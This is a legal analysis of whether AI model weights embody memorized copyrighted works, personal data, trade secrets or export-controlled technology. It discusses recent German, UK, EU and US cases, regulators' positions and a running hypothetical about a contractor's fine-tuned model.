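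### Song lyrics in ChatGPT

GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters and composers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. ChatGPT had reproduced them almost word for word. It had no internet access at the time, as MediaLaws notes in *GEMA v OpenAI*, so it could not have looked them up. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA.

The court first had to decide whether the models had memorized the lyrics, so it compared the originals with the models' answers to simple prompts. According to PwC's *LG München*, the court ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex.

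The court then had to decide whether memorization is reproduction, which German law reserves to the author. It held that it is, according to the headnotes to the published judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), because the work is physically fixed in the model and can be made perceptible indirectly. In Taylor Wessing's (2025) translation, the court found the lyrics "reproducibly fixed" in the parameters and left open how memorization works in detail. GEMA therefore didn't have to show which weights held which song.

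OpenAI relied on an EU exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of text to find patterns. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, reports that the court applied the exception to preparing training data but not to training the model. The court told OpenAI to stop storing the lyrics on any infrastructure in Germany, according to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI*. OpenAI's appeal was still pending on 31 July 2026, when the German music site laut.de published *KI-Urteil*.

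Förster (2026) finds some support for the ruling among German legal scholars, but it also has critics. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* objects that GEMA's evidence concerned what ChatGPT could be induced to write, and that the court had to assume what those outputs revealed about the parameters. Wyczik, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, argues that the court treated the mere possibility of reconstructing a work as infringement, even with no physical copy in the model.

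The first objection is weak for long texts. In the matched comparison by Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, a model almost never produced 50 correct tokens of a passage it hadn't seen, so when a model outputs a whole lyric, that is good evidence that the model has stored it. Wyczik's objection is harder to answer with experiments, because it concerns what the law should count as a copy.

### Melodies in a music generator

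On 31 July 2026 the same chamber of the Munich court ruled against Suno, a US company whose model turns text prompts into songs. The case concerned six compositions, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". According to Conventus Law, GEMA's prompts contained only the lyrics, the title and a style tag, but the outputs still followed the original melodies. The same words could be set to different music, so the court concluded that the melodies had come from the model.

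GEMA had repeated each prompt between 4 and 176 times, and Suno said GEMA had provoked the results. The court answered that repeating an identical prompt doesn't steer a model, because the probabilities stay the same each time. One matching output per song was enough. If a match took 176 attempts, its chance on each attempt was roughly 0.6%, though an estimate from a single success has a wide margin of error. The court found that the weights contained a copy even though an ordinary user would rarely have heard the match.

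Suno also argued that its model's parameters could not hold even 1% of the training data. The court replied that GEMA had alleged storage of only six works. The same reply would apply to the contractor, because its 2,000 documents would fill only a tiny fraction of its model's capacity.

The Suno ruling goes further than the OpenAI one. In the OpenAI case, the court described the lyrics as taken over completely, but in the Suno case it held that a copy need not be exact and that the test is which parts of a work the model has kept. It compared the weights to a JPEG image file, whose information is scattered, and to an MP3, which discards detail that listeners won't miss. It also held that Suno communicated the songs to the public by offering the model, even before anyone retrieved them. Suno can still appeal.

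### Photographs in Stable Diffusion

In London, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. In closing submissions, Getty abandoned its claim about training. That left a claim of secondary infringement, which under UK law can include importing or distributing an "article" that is an "infringing copy". Getty argued the model's weights were such an article.

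In November 2025 High Court judge Joanna Smith agreed with Getty that an article can be intangible, so a downloaded file could count as one. But she held that an infringing copy must have contained a copy of the work at some point. In an earlier case, a memory chip that briefly held copied material was an infringing copy only while it held that material. Stable Diffusion's weights had never held a copy. Training on Getty's photographs had changed the weights, but both sides agreed that they didn't store the photographs' visual information.

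William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI* makes the same point about Getty's case. Getty never said that the model stored its works. It argued that the model was an infringing copy because making the weights would have infringed copyright, and the judge rejected this argument.

The judge also made findings in case a higher court disagreed with her. People in the UK had downloaded the weights, perhaps millions of times, and she accepted that a download counts as importation. Using Stability's hosted service does not, because the model stays on servers abroad. Taylor Wessing (2026) concludes that a win for Getty on appeal would cover the downloadable version but presumably not the web version, which would give Stability a way around the ruling.

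In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal. She called the meaning of "infringing copy" a question on which reasonable lawyers may differ (High Court of Justice, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, 2025). According to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*, Getty was due to argue the point before the Court of Appeal in November 2026.

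### Why Munich and London disagreed

The two courts disagree less than their results suggest, since both asked whether the model contained a copy. GEMA brought outputs that matched its songs, whereas Getty accepted that the weights didn't store its images. A claimant with evidence like GEMA's might have done better in London, but the judge would have had to decide whether a work encoded as probabilities counts as stored.

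The statutes also matter. German law implements an EU right that covers direct or indirect reproduction "by any means and in any form, in whole or in part". Getty had dropped its claim about training, so it had to argue that the finished model fell under a provision on dealing in infringing articles. Under that provision, Stability could dispute what the file was, and the copying during training was irrelevant.

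The EU's Court of Justice may not resolve the question soon. Its first case on generative AI, *Like Company v Google*, includes questions about training. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), issued in November, advises the court to reject those questions as hypothetical because nothing showed that Google had trained its models on the claimant's articles. The opinion discusses them anyway, including the status of the trained model, but warns that some of its views on them are provisional. It doesn't bind the court.

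### The American debate

US law defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed "by any method now known or later developed", and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, directly or with the aid of a machine. In *The Files are in the Computer* (2025), A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann argue that a model meets this definition for any work it has memorized, with the weights as the object and the computer that runs them as the machine. They say a model has memorized a work if someone can reconstruct a nearly exact copy of a substantial part of the work from the model, by any means.

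On this view, the copying happens during training, and an output that matches a training work only reveals the copy. AI companies often reply that weights contain patterns, not works. Cooper and Grimmelmann answer that a pattern detailed enough to regenerate a work is one way of encoding it.

The US Copyright Office took a similar position in May 2025, in the pre-publication version of its report on generative AI training. The Office said that the status of the weights depends on whether the model has retained or memorized substantial protected expression from the work in question. If it has, copying the weights may infringe copyright, even when the person copying them had no part in the training. That could include everyone who downloads a published model. The report doesn't bind judges.

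In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) predict that courts will apply a narrower rule, finding a copy only where the work is straightforward to extract in outputs. Cooper wrote both papers, but the second forecasts what judges will do and calls that outcome unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented AI companies in some of the cases the paper discusses.

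US courts have not yet ruled on whether a model contains a copy of a particular work. Some have rejected the broader claim that a model is a derivative work of everything in its training data, but Lemley and Cooper note that this leaves the narrower question open. The Munich court applied US law to Suno's training and also left the status of the weights undecided.

### Personal data

Data-protection authorities considered the question earlier. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about an identifiable person. Whether someone is identifiable depends on all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use to identify them, given the cost and time required.

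In July 2024 Hamburg's data-protection authority argued in a discussion paper that large language models store no personal data. A model splits a name into tokens and learns how those tokens relate to others. The authority reasoned that a token on its own doesn't identify anyone, unlike identifiers such as IP addresses, which EU judges have treated as personal data because they can point to a particular person. It also doubted that an attack that requires disproportionate effort or breaks the law could count as a reasonable means of identification.

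If Hamburg's data protection authority is right, merely storing a model isn't processing personal data, and people can't demand that their data be deleted from the weights. They can still object to what a chatbot writes about them.

The argument that individual tokens don't identify anyone doesn't show that a model's weights contain no personal information. A list of names identifies people even though the letters it is written in don't. Similarly, information about a person can lie in the learned relations between tokens, which is where the extraction experiments found training text.

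The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, rejected Hamburg's general conclusion in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. It said that information from training data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, represented as mathematical objects. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract that data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, using the means reasonably likely to be used. Authorities must decide this case by case.

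The Board expects developers to provide evidence that a model is anonymous. It lists attacks they should test against, including membership inference and reconstruction of training data. The amount of testing needed depends partly on who can access the model, so published weights need to resist more than a model that only a company's employees can use. A model built to supply personal data from its training set can't be anonymous. The contractor built its model for a similar purpose, to answer questions from its documents.

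France's data protection authority, the CNIL, followed the Board's approach in its July 2025 guidance, which explains how developers can test whether the GDPR applies to their models. In September 2025 the Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB*, which didn't involve AI, that data with names replaced by codes may be personal for an organization that can reverse the codes but not for a recipient that can't. By the same reasoning, a model could hold personal data for one recipient but not for another.

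Both authorities also considered models trained unlawfully. Hamburg said unlawful training doesn't by itself make later use of the model unlawful. The Board reached a similar result, but only for a model that is anonymous and whose later use involves no personal data. The GDPR would then not apply to the later use, although the developer could still be responsible for the training. This comes close to an official rule for when a model has laundered its data, and the rule depends on how little personal data anyone can recover from the model.

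### Where the two tests differ

The Munich court, the High Court, and Cooper and Grimmelmann all apply a storage test, though the Munich court used recovered outputs as evidence. Hamburg's main argument was also about storage. The Board applies a recovery test, and Lemley and Cooper expect US judges to do the same.

The choice could change how much of *The Da Vinci Code* counts as stored in Llama 3.1 70B. The model had apparently memorized 68.5% of the book, and a court that accepted statistical evidence of storage could count all of that. If the court instead required practical recovery, it would count the extractable 12.3%, or less, since few people would make 100,000 attempts.

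The result of a recovery test can also change after release, as extraction methods improve or someone trains the model further. The contractor could publish weights that pass in 2026 and fail in 2029. The information stored in a given file stays the same, though the evidence about it might change.

A storage test has the opposite weakness, because taken literally it could make a developer liable for text that nobody will ever read. It also gives little guidance on how strong a trace must be. If training raised the probability of the right curing temperature from 0.4% to 0.5%, the weights would have stored some information about it, but few people would call that a copy.

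### Secrets are a separate question

Neither test binds a court deciding whether weights disclose a secret, since secrecy law uses different terms and addresses a different kind of harm. The Munich rulings are first-instance decisions on the meaning of reproduction, the High Court was interpreting "infringing copy" in a UK statute, and the Board was interpreting anonymity.

Copyright doesn't protect a bare fact such as a curing temperature of 187 °C, and the GDPR doesn't cover it either, because it isn't information about a person.

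A supplier could still borrow the reasoning in GEMA by asking the model simple questions, showing that it answers correctly, and arguing that nobody needs to locate those answers in the file. The supplier would have more trouble ruling out chance, because one correct temperature might be a guess. But suppose the supplier asked for ten unrelated figures, and a comparison model trained without the sheets had a 1 in 20 chance of getting each one right. If its guesses were independent, that model would have about a 1 in 10 trillion chance of getting all ten right.

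## Trade-secret law and models trained on secrets

Unlike copyright, trade-secret law can protect the supplier's curing temperature. In the United States the supplier could sue under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, and nearly every state has a similar law. The federal definitions, in the United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), cover technical information of every kind, "whether tangible or intangible", in any form of storage, though they don't mention machine-learning models. A temperature of 187 °C therefore doesn't stop being a trade secret just because training has encoded it in weights. It is harder to decide which acts involving those weights are unlawful.

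### Secrecy, value and protection

To be a trade secret, information must not be generally known to people who could profit from it, or readily ascertainable by them through proper means. It must have economic value for that reason, and its owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.

The temperature probably qualifies as a trade secret if rivals would need months of trials to find it, but not if they could look it up in a handbook, even if the supplier stamped "confidential" on every sheet. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict*, a federal appeals court ordered a new trial in July 2026 because the jury was wrongly told that the defendant must prove the secrets were lawfully discoverable. A supplier suing in the same circuit should expect to prove that its figure was not readily ascertainable. A comparison model trained without the sheets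 could help test this. If that model also gives 187 °C, the result would weaken the supplier's case.

Careless use of AI can also undermine an owner's claim to have protected a secret. IPWatchdog's *Navigating Recent Developments in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection* (2026) discusses *Trinidad v. OpenAI*, a case about losing protection by voluntarily uploading confidential information to an AI platform. The supplier is in a better position because it gave the sheets to a customer that had promised confidentiality, and the customer, not the supplier, trained a model on them.

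### Training, release and distillation

Misappropriation means acquiring, disclosing or using a secret in a way the statute forbids. Acquisition is unlawful if the person knows, or has reason to know, that the secret came through improper means such as theft, bribery or breach of a duty of secrecy. The contractor received the sheets lawfully, so the supplier would have to rely on disclosure or use.

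Training a model on a trade secret appears to count as using it. The statute doesn't define "use," but the *Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition*, an influential summary of US law, defines it broadly. Use includes exploiting a secret in a way likely to harm the owner or enrich the user, and relying on one to speed up research. Fine-tuning on the sheets fits that description even if nobody can extract any figures from the model afterwards.

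The contractor's main defence would be consent. If its agreement lets it use the sheets to assemble and maintain turbines, an internal assistant that helps engineers do this may be allowed. Selling the model to other turbine makers probably wouldn't be.

Publishing the weights may also count as disclosure, which the statute also leaves undefined. The supplier would argue that posting a document discloses its contents before anyone reads it, and that posting a model does the same. The contractor would answer that it had published numbers, not a temperature. A court might well consider how easily a recipient can extract the temperature. A model that gives 187 °C in reply to a plain question is hard to distinguish from a posted document. The contractor's argument is stronger if a recipient has to compare two models and test a short list of temperatures in a workshop. If the recipient gets only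 a benefit derived from the secret, without learning the secret itself, the supplier is left with its claim about use.

The contractor couldn't easily excuse itself by saying it didn't know what the weights contained. The statute's knowledge requirement concerns how a person acquired the secret, and the contractor knew how it had acquired this one.

If the contractor distills its first model by training a student model on that model's answers, it uses the sheets again, though less directly. Passing the student on discloses the temperature only if the student has learned it. An outside company that trains the student is liable for use only if it knows, or has reason to know, where the information came from.

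### The European rule on goods

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive (2016/943) more explicitly covers goods that benefit from a misused secret. Article 2(4) defines "infringing goods" as goods whose design, characteristics, functioning, production process or marketing significantly benefits from a trade secret that someone unlawfully acquired, used or disclosed. The definition doesn't require the goods to contain the secret in a form a buyer could read. Under Article 4(5), making, selling or importing such goods is itself an unlawful use if the person knew, or ought to have known, that the secret had been used unlawfully.

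A student model might therefore be an infringing good even if no prompt can make it output 187 °C. That would depend largely on how a court interprets "significantly". Suppose fine-tuning on all 2,000 documents raises a model's accuracy at diagnosing faults from 60% to 75%, and fine-tuning without the supplier's sheets raises it to 74%. The supplier's secrets account for one point of the 15-point gain, which a court might dismiss as trivial. Their share of the gain could be much larger on questions about seals alone.

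The Directive doesn't define "goods" either. A model that a company sells as a download resembles a product, but hosted access looks more like a service, so a developer could argue that the rule doesn't cover hosted access.

### xAI v. OpenAI

The most prominent recent American case concerned files that employees allegedly took, not model weights. Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, after eight engineers and executives left xAI. One of them, Xuechen Li, had allegedly uploaded xAI's entire source code to a personal cloud account while OpenAI was recruiting him.

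Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's case against OpenAI on 24 February 2026 but let xAI amend its complaint. In an order quoted in Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026), she found that xAI had made allegations about the employees but none showing that OpenAI had encouraged theft or that the employees had used stolen secrets at OpenAI. Her earlier tentative view, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Questions for Hearing* (2026), was that holding employers liable just for hiring someone who had taken files would come close to making them liable for mere possession.

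The amended complaint focused on a presentation Li gave during recruitment. His slides allegedly covered xAI's training recipes, and the first page was marked confidential. In the *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend* of 15 June 2026, Lin held that these facts didn't show that OpenAI knew, or should have known, that it was hearing trade secrets. The interviewers might never have seen or heard the label, or might have thought it referred to Li's confidentiality agreement with OpenAI.

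Lin added that knowledge alone would not have saved the claim, because acquisition requires active conduct and OpenAI had, at most, passively received the secrets. Use is a separate act, and xAI could have sued over it if OpenAI had knowingly put xAI's secret methods into its own training, but xAI had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI had done so.

xAI may have weakened its case by obtaining an early order that kept Li from working at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that he had deleted its material. OpenAI then withdrew its job offer, so Li never had a chance to use the secrets there.

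MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026) reports that xAI filed its opening appeal brief on 24 August, arguing that Lin had set "an impossibly high bar" for trade-secret complaints. The district court did not decide whether weights disclose a secret, and no published US decision appears to have done so.

### CreateAI v. Bot Auto

A Texas appeal decided on 15 September 2026 came closer to addressing training. CreateAI, formerly the self-driving truck company TuSimple, accused Bot Auto of taking its methods for labelling road data. CreateAI's former chief executive had founded Bot Auto. Brown (2026) explains in *What happens to a trade secret when technology moves on?* that CreateAI used several convolutional neural networks, an older design for processing images. People had to label huge numbers of pictures before those networks could learn from them.

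Bot Auto used a single transformer, which needed far less manual labelling. CreateAI pointed out that both companies sorted some data into "red" and "green" classes. The court found that this didn't show Bot Auto had taken CreateAI's much more detailed system, which the evidence suggested would have been of little use to a transformer.

The court was reviewing the denial of a temporary injunction on a preliminary record, and it had other reasons for ruling against CreateAI, including that the company had shown its trucks' sensor layout to investors and had not proved irreparable harm. So the decision doesn't establish that obsolete secrets lose protection, but it does show how a defendant can contest derived benefit by arguing that the secret couldn't have helped its system. The contractor would struggle to make that argument about process sheets, because any language model can train on text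 and a curing temperature is equally useful whatever the model's architecture.

### Proving that a file shaped a model

In an ordinary case, the owner may notice a rival calling its customers or selling a suspiciously similar part. Sarah Tishler, a trade-secret lawyer, argues in Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* that AI models offer fewer visible signs. Even their developers can't fully explain how particular inputs produce particular abilities. To reach discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, the owner has to allege enough facts to make misappropriation plausible, but many of those facts are inside the defendant's systems. xAI asked Lin to give it six months to gather more facts, and she refused.

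Courts have accepted indirect evidence of trade-secret misuse. In *WeRide v. Kun Huang* (2019), a former executive's new company showed advanced self-driving abilities ten weeks after he left WeRide. An expert testified that nobody could have developed them independently in that time. The new company had also put its radar in the same unusual position on the roof, the only place where WeRide's code would have been useful. In another case, the evidence was that two products shared odd bugs. Commercial success alone is not enough, according to a 2022 appeals ruling in *CAE Integrated v. Moov*. Midpage's *CreateAI Holdings, Inc. F/K/A TuSimple Holdings, Inc. v. Bot Auto TX Inc* (2025) lists that ruling among the authorities in the CreateAI dispute.

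The language-model equivalent of a shared bug would be an error that appears only in the supplier's sheets. If the contractor's model repeats a misprinted part number from a sheet, that is better evidence that it was trained on the sheets than a correct temperature, which it could have learned elsewhere. Because the weights are public, the supplier can look for such errors and run membership tests before it sues. It could test less if the contractor offered only hosted access.

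Discovery could give the supplier direct proof of what it had only inferred. The most useful records would be the list of training files, the settings for each run, saved intermediate versions of the model, and messages about why the contractor chose the data. For a student model, the supplier would also want the teacher model's answers and the prompts that produced them. Query records alone would be ambiguous. Tishler notes that a company accused of distillation could say it used another model's answers to check its own model, not to train it, and that both activities can involve large volumes of similar queries.

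A court could also have an expert run the leakage test described earlier, by fine-tuning the base model again without the supplier's sheets or anything copied from them. Three passes over 2 million tokens with an 8-billion-weight model take roughly 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> arithmetic operations, which a few modern AI chips can do in less than an hour, though the test would be impractical for a frontier model. Several runs with different random settings would show whether the suspicious figures depend on the sheets.

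### Whether the secret survives release

The temperature is still a secret at the time of the upload, so the supplier would keep its claim against the contractor even if the temperature later became public, but could lose its rights against everyone else.

Courts have faced a similar problem with secrets posted online. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeals court said that posting a secret online does not necessarily destroy it if the posting is so obscure or brief that the relevant competitors don't learn the secret. The court found that the software in that case had spread so widely that it was probably no longer secret.

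A fact in a model's weights can stay obscure even when the model is widely distributed. If 50,000 people download the contractor's model and none asks about the seal, the temperature is not generally known among turbine makers. It might still be readily ascertainable, depending on whether a competitor would know what to ask, how often the model answers correctly, and how much work it takes to confirm the answer.

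A person who downloads a public file and types a question has deceived no one, though the supplier could object that asking a leaked model is not a "proper means" of learning a secret. Legal Era notes that courts have not directly addressed whether information that generative AI gives in response to queries is readily ascertainable. While the question is unsettled, the supplier has a better chance of keeping its secret if it gets the file removed before anyone posts the figure in a forum.

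### People who download the model

Someone who downloads the model with no reason to suspect its origin is not liable for ordinary use. The statute requires that, at the time of use or disclosure, the person knew or had reason to know that the information came through improper means or a breach of duty. An innocent engineer could therefore ask the model about the seal, get 187 °C and use that figure.

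But if the supplier sends a convincing warning, later use could be misappropriation, because the engineer would now know that the figure came through someone who owed the supplier a duty. A separate rule covers secrets learned by accident or mistake, but only if the person finds out before materially changing position, for example by building a production line around the figure. The rule on breached duties has no such limit, so an investment made in good faith might not protect the engineer from a claim about continued use.

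Running the model without learning the secret is a harder case. In *Silvaco v. Intel* (2010), Intel had bought and run software that another company had allegedly built with Silvaco's stolen source code. A California appeals court compared Intel to someone who eats a pie without using the recipe. A downloader who uses the contractor's model to write emails resembles Intel. But a model, unlike most compiled software, may answer questions about the secrets it was built from, so a downloader who asks it for the curing temperature is closer to someone who reads the recipe.

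If the temperature is still secret, the statute and these decisions suggest the following results:

| What the downloader does | Before learning of the breach | After learning of it |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the file without using it | Not liable | Probably not liable for mere possession |
| Uses the model for unrelated work | Not liable | Unclear, but *Silvaco* helps the downloader |
| Gets the temperature and uses it | Not liable | Probably liable for further use |
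| Publishes another copy of the weights | Not liable | Possibly liable for disclosure |

*xAI v. OpenAI* suggests that a vague warning is not enough. Judge Lin distinguished an earlier case in which the document bore the owner's name and the recipient had been told not to show it to others. A weights file has no company stamp or page headings, so the supplier would have to identify the model and explain the breach without revealing the secret temperature to everyone who downloaded it.

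Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* raises the case of a startup that builds on an open model several steps removed from the original wrong. It is unclear how much such a startup must investigate before it has "reason to know". Liu and colleagues found that fine-tuning can bring back memorized text. Tishler infers that a company that fine-tunes a commercial model on its own data might accidentally revive another company's secret, even if the two companies have never dealt with each other.

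### Distilling someone else's hosted model

The 2026 distillation allegations raise a different claim, in which the secrets are the teacher model's own weights and training methods. Whether another company may train a rival model on the teacher's answers depends largely on whether doing so is reverse engineering, which the federal statute expressly excludes from improper means.

Distillers can argue that if a company may buy a competitor's machine and take it apart, it should also be able to pay for a chatbot and study its answers. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) thinks a trade-secret claim against the alleged distillation is very unlikely to succeed under current law, because the developer gives the answers to anyone with an account and the distiller never obtains the weights. Sokhansanj thinks the claim would be stronger if distillers had obtained hidden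 reasoning or the probabilities of individual tokens, but finds no evidence that they have. On that view, training a student model on token probabilities (soft labels) carries more legal risk than training it on ordinary answers.

The other side relies on *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), in which a bot collected more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. Although each quote was public, the appeals court held that taking so many by machine could be improper because no human could practicably have done it. Tishler thinks a court could easily extend this reasoning to distillation. Sokhansanj objects that *Compulife* involved a proprietary database and alleged copying of code, whereas a distiller gets neither the teacher's database nor its code. This objection is strong because enough quotes can reconstruct most of a database, while a student model may imitate its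 teacher with quite different weights.

Many AI companies' terms of service forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs, which complicates the analogy with taking apart a machine. Hrdy (2025) notes in *Trade Secrecy Meets Generative AI* that courts have treated data scraping as improper means in software cases, especially where the terms prohibited it. But if breaching any term counted as improper means, a company could eliminate the reverse-engineering exception by adding a clause to its terms. Using fake accounts or trying to get around a ban is easier to call improper, because the statute lists misrepresentation as an improper means.

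In a 2025 lawsuit, the medical AI company OpenEvidence accused Pathway Medical of using deceptive prompts to extract its secrets. The case might have settled part of this question, but according to Steptoe, OpenEvidence later dropped its trade-secret claims, while its contract claims survived a motion to dismiss. European law is no clearer. *You wouldn't steal a car or clone Claude* points out that the Directive's recitals accept reverse engineering of lawfully acquired products unless a contract restricts it, which leaves room for the same dispute over terms of service.

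The supplier's position is different from an AI developer's. Suppose the contractor offers its model through a website and a rival distils it, knowing that the model contains the supplier's secrets. The statute forbids knowingly using a secret that came through a person who owed its owner a duty, even if the user obtained it without improper means. The exception for reverse engineering might therefore not protect the rival, unless the website had already made the temperature readily ascertainable.

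### Money and deleted models

Under 18 U.S.C. § 1836, a court can forbid further misappropriation and order steps to protect the secret. It can award damages for the owner's losses and any unjust enrichment those losses don't already cover, or a reasonable royalty instead. If the misappropriation was willful and malicious, the court can award additional damages of up to twice that amount.

Unjust enrichment is a suitable remedy for derived benefit because it measures what the defendant gained. Suppose a rival had to find the right temperature among 40 equally likely ones, testing them one at a time at $20,000 each. It would need 20.5 tests on average. If the contractor's model gives the rival a list of five that includes the right one, the average falls to three, saving $350,000. Courts don't always award avoided costs. In *Syntel v. TriZetto* (2023), the federal appeals court in New York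 refused them where the owner's secret had kept its value and an injunction prevented further use. A supplier whose secret was exposed through public weights could argue that its case is different.

The supplier could also sue for breach of contract, where it might matter less what the model stored. Mealey's *Federal Circuit Reinstates $82M Damages Ruling Against Ford In Trade Secret Case* (2026) reports that an appeals court reinstated a jury's breach-of-contract award to a company suing Ford over software secrets. The court also held that the trial judge had wrongly barred the company from seeking recovery for unjust enrichment.

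An order to delete the model is the most direct remedy. The US Federal Trade Commission used it in a 2021 consumer-protection settlement that required the photo-app company Everalbum to delete models it had built with users' photos. A court in a trade-secret case could base a similar order on its power to require protective steps. In Europe, Article 12 of the EU Trade Secrets Directive expressly allows courts to order the destruction of infringing goods and of electronic files that contain or embody a secret.

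The contractor loses little by deleting its fine-tuned model, since it can fine-tune the public base model again without the supplier's sheets. It would be far harder to justify making a developer destroy an entire model because its pre-training data included one stolen document among billions. The order would also have to cover adapters, backups and any student model that carries the secret, and the court might want an expert to keep a sealed copy as evidence. An order against the contractor alone would not cover copies that other people had already downloaded.

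## Export controls and the publication of weights

A supplier can give up its trade secret by agreeing to publish it. Export controls protect a government's interests, so the supplier's consent wouldn't settle whether the contractor may publish its model. Suppose the sheet with the curing temperature describes a part that the US government wants to keep out of certain countries. The contractor then has to work out whether posting the weights exports that temperature.

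Two sets of US regulations could apply. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use items (those with both civilian and military uses). The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and other defence articles on the US Munitions List. A seal for a power-station turbine would normally fall under the EAR, while one for a military jet engine might fall under the ITAR. The contractor's 2,000 documents could include some covered by each set of regulations.

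### What the regulations control

The EAR control "technology". The statute behind them defines this as information, "in tangible or intangible form", that is necessary to develop, produce or use an item, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Many entries on the Commerce Department's control list cover only technology "required" for the listed item, meaning the part peculiarly responsible for the item's controlled performance. If the list covers seals that survive extreme heat, the curing temperature that gives a seal this property is required technology, but the instructions for packing the seals in boxes are not.

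The ITAR's equivalent is "technical data". Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes it as information necessary to design, develop, operate or produce defence articles, whether it comes from an engineer, a photocopier or an AI model. The definition reprinted by CustomsMobile also includes software directly related to defence articles but excludes general engineering principles commonly taught in schools.

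Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, sending an item out of the United States in any manner is an export. So is releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, which the EAR call a deemed export to that person's home country. A release happens when a foreign person's inspection of an item reveals technology, or when someone passes the technology on in speech or writing. The ITAR definition in CustomsMobile's *§ 120.56* also covers using passwords and similar access information to let a foreign person see unencrypted technical data.

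If a Canadian engineer in the contractor's US office asks the model for the curing temperature and gets 187 °C, the contractor has probably made a deemed export to Canada. Whether that export needs a licence depends on the technology and the country. Sending a controlled drawing abroad is an export even if nobody there looks at it. If weights count as technology, the same is true of copying them to a server in another country.

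### Content, origin or function

Neither set of regulations has an entry for weights trained on controlled documents. Existing international standards define technical data to include blueprints, formulae, tables and models. In a 2026 analysis for SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, Kolja Brockmann concludes that this definition could conceivably include trained AI models. The word "models" is weak evidence for that reading, since Mayer Brown traces its use in the EAR back to at least 1996, long before today's AI.

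A control based on content would still apply only if the model contained something required for a listed item. An ordinary chatbot probably doesn't, since a manufacturer can make the seal without it. The contractor's model is harder to classify. If it reliably gives 187 °C, the weights contain a required figure, but most of the 16 gigabytes has nothing to do with seals. A company can remove one controlled page from a 500-page manual before sending the rest abroad, but the contractor has no comparable way to remove the temperature from the weights.

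Officials could instead look at the model's function. Under the standards Brockmann describes, governments can control software "specially designed or modified" for the development, production or use of a controlled item. Brockmann suggests looking for signs of this at each stage of a model's development. Basic learning algorithms are usually too general to qualify. How developers choose, structure and label data shows more about their purpose, especially when an arms manufacturer commissions a private dataset. Some countries apply the test more strictly than others, and Brockmann warns that controlling every widely useful model would seriously disrupt trade.

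The contractor chose documents about turbines and trained a model on them to help engineers build and maintain turbines, so the model's purpose is clear. The model might count as software modified for production even if nobody could recover a single figure from it. This makes the function test the best suited to derived benefit.

Origin matters mostly after information has left the country. According to Bureau of Industry and Security guidance, US technology keeps its US origin when someone abroad redraws it, consults it or mixes it with other technology. Foreign technology "drawn from" controlled US technology can therefore remain under the EAR if the US share of its value exceeds a limit, usually 25%, or 10% for a small group of embargoed countries.

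Suppose a German company trains a student model on the contractor's answers, and controlled US technology accounts for 15% of the value of the student's contents. The company could probably send the student to Brazil without a US licence, but not to Iran. For some gas-turbine technology, no share is small enough to be exempt. These rules cover engineers who borrow from American drawings, which is the closest existing counterpart to distillation. They include no method for valuing one fact among billions of weights. A student that learned no controlled technology would not fall under them just because its teacher model was American.

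Deemed exports include technology and source code but not object code, the version of a program that a computer runs and people can't readily read. If weights are object code, the contractor can let a foreign engineer copy the file in its US office without a deemed export, though sending the file abroad is still an export. But a controlled temperature in one of the model's answers is technology even if the weights are object code.

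### Whether publication frees the data

The EAR do not cover most information that is already public. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* defines unclassified technology or software as "published" when it has been made available to the public without restrictions on further dissemination. Posting it on a public website qualifies. The contractor's weights would qualify if anyone could download them and pass them on. They might not if users had to accept a licence that forbade redistribution, or if the contractor approved each download.

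Publishing the weights doesn't necessarily publish the temperature they contain. If the model outputs 187 °C in response to a plain question, the public can get the figure almost as easily as from a web page. If a recipient has to compare two models and test a list of candidate temperatures in a workshop to find it, BIS could reasonably treat the weights as published but the temperature as still controlled.

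This leaves the contractor with an awkward choice of arguments. It could deny exporting the temperature by arguing that the weights don't reveal it. On that argument, though, the temperature was never published, and anyone who later extracts it in the United States and sends it abroad may need a licence. Or the contractor could argue that the weights made the temperature public. That would put the temperature outside the EAR, but it would also concede the disclosure that the supplier needs to prove in a trade-secret case.

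The EAR exclusion doesn't require the publisher to have permission. Read literally, it applies even if publishing breaks the contractor's promise to the supplier. The wording gives BIS little support for objecting that a company shouldn't escape a licence requirement by giving the information to everyone at once. The contractor would still be liable for exporting the weights before the exclusion applied, for example by sending them to a partner in Brazil the day before posting them. The exclusion covers only unclassified information, so leaking classified technical data doesn't release it from export controls.

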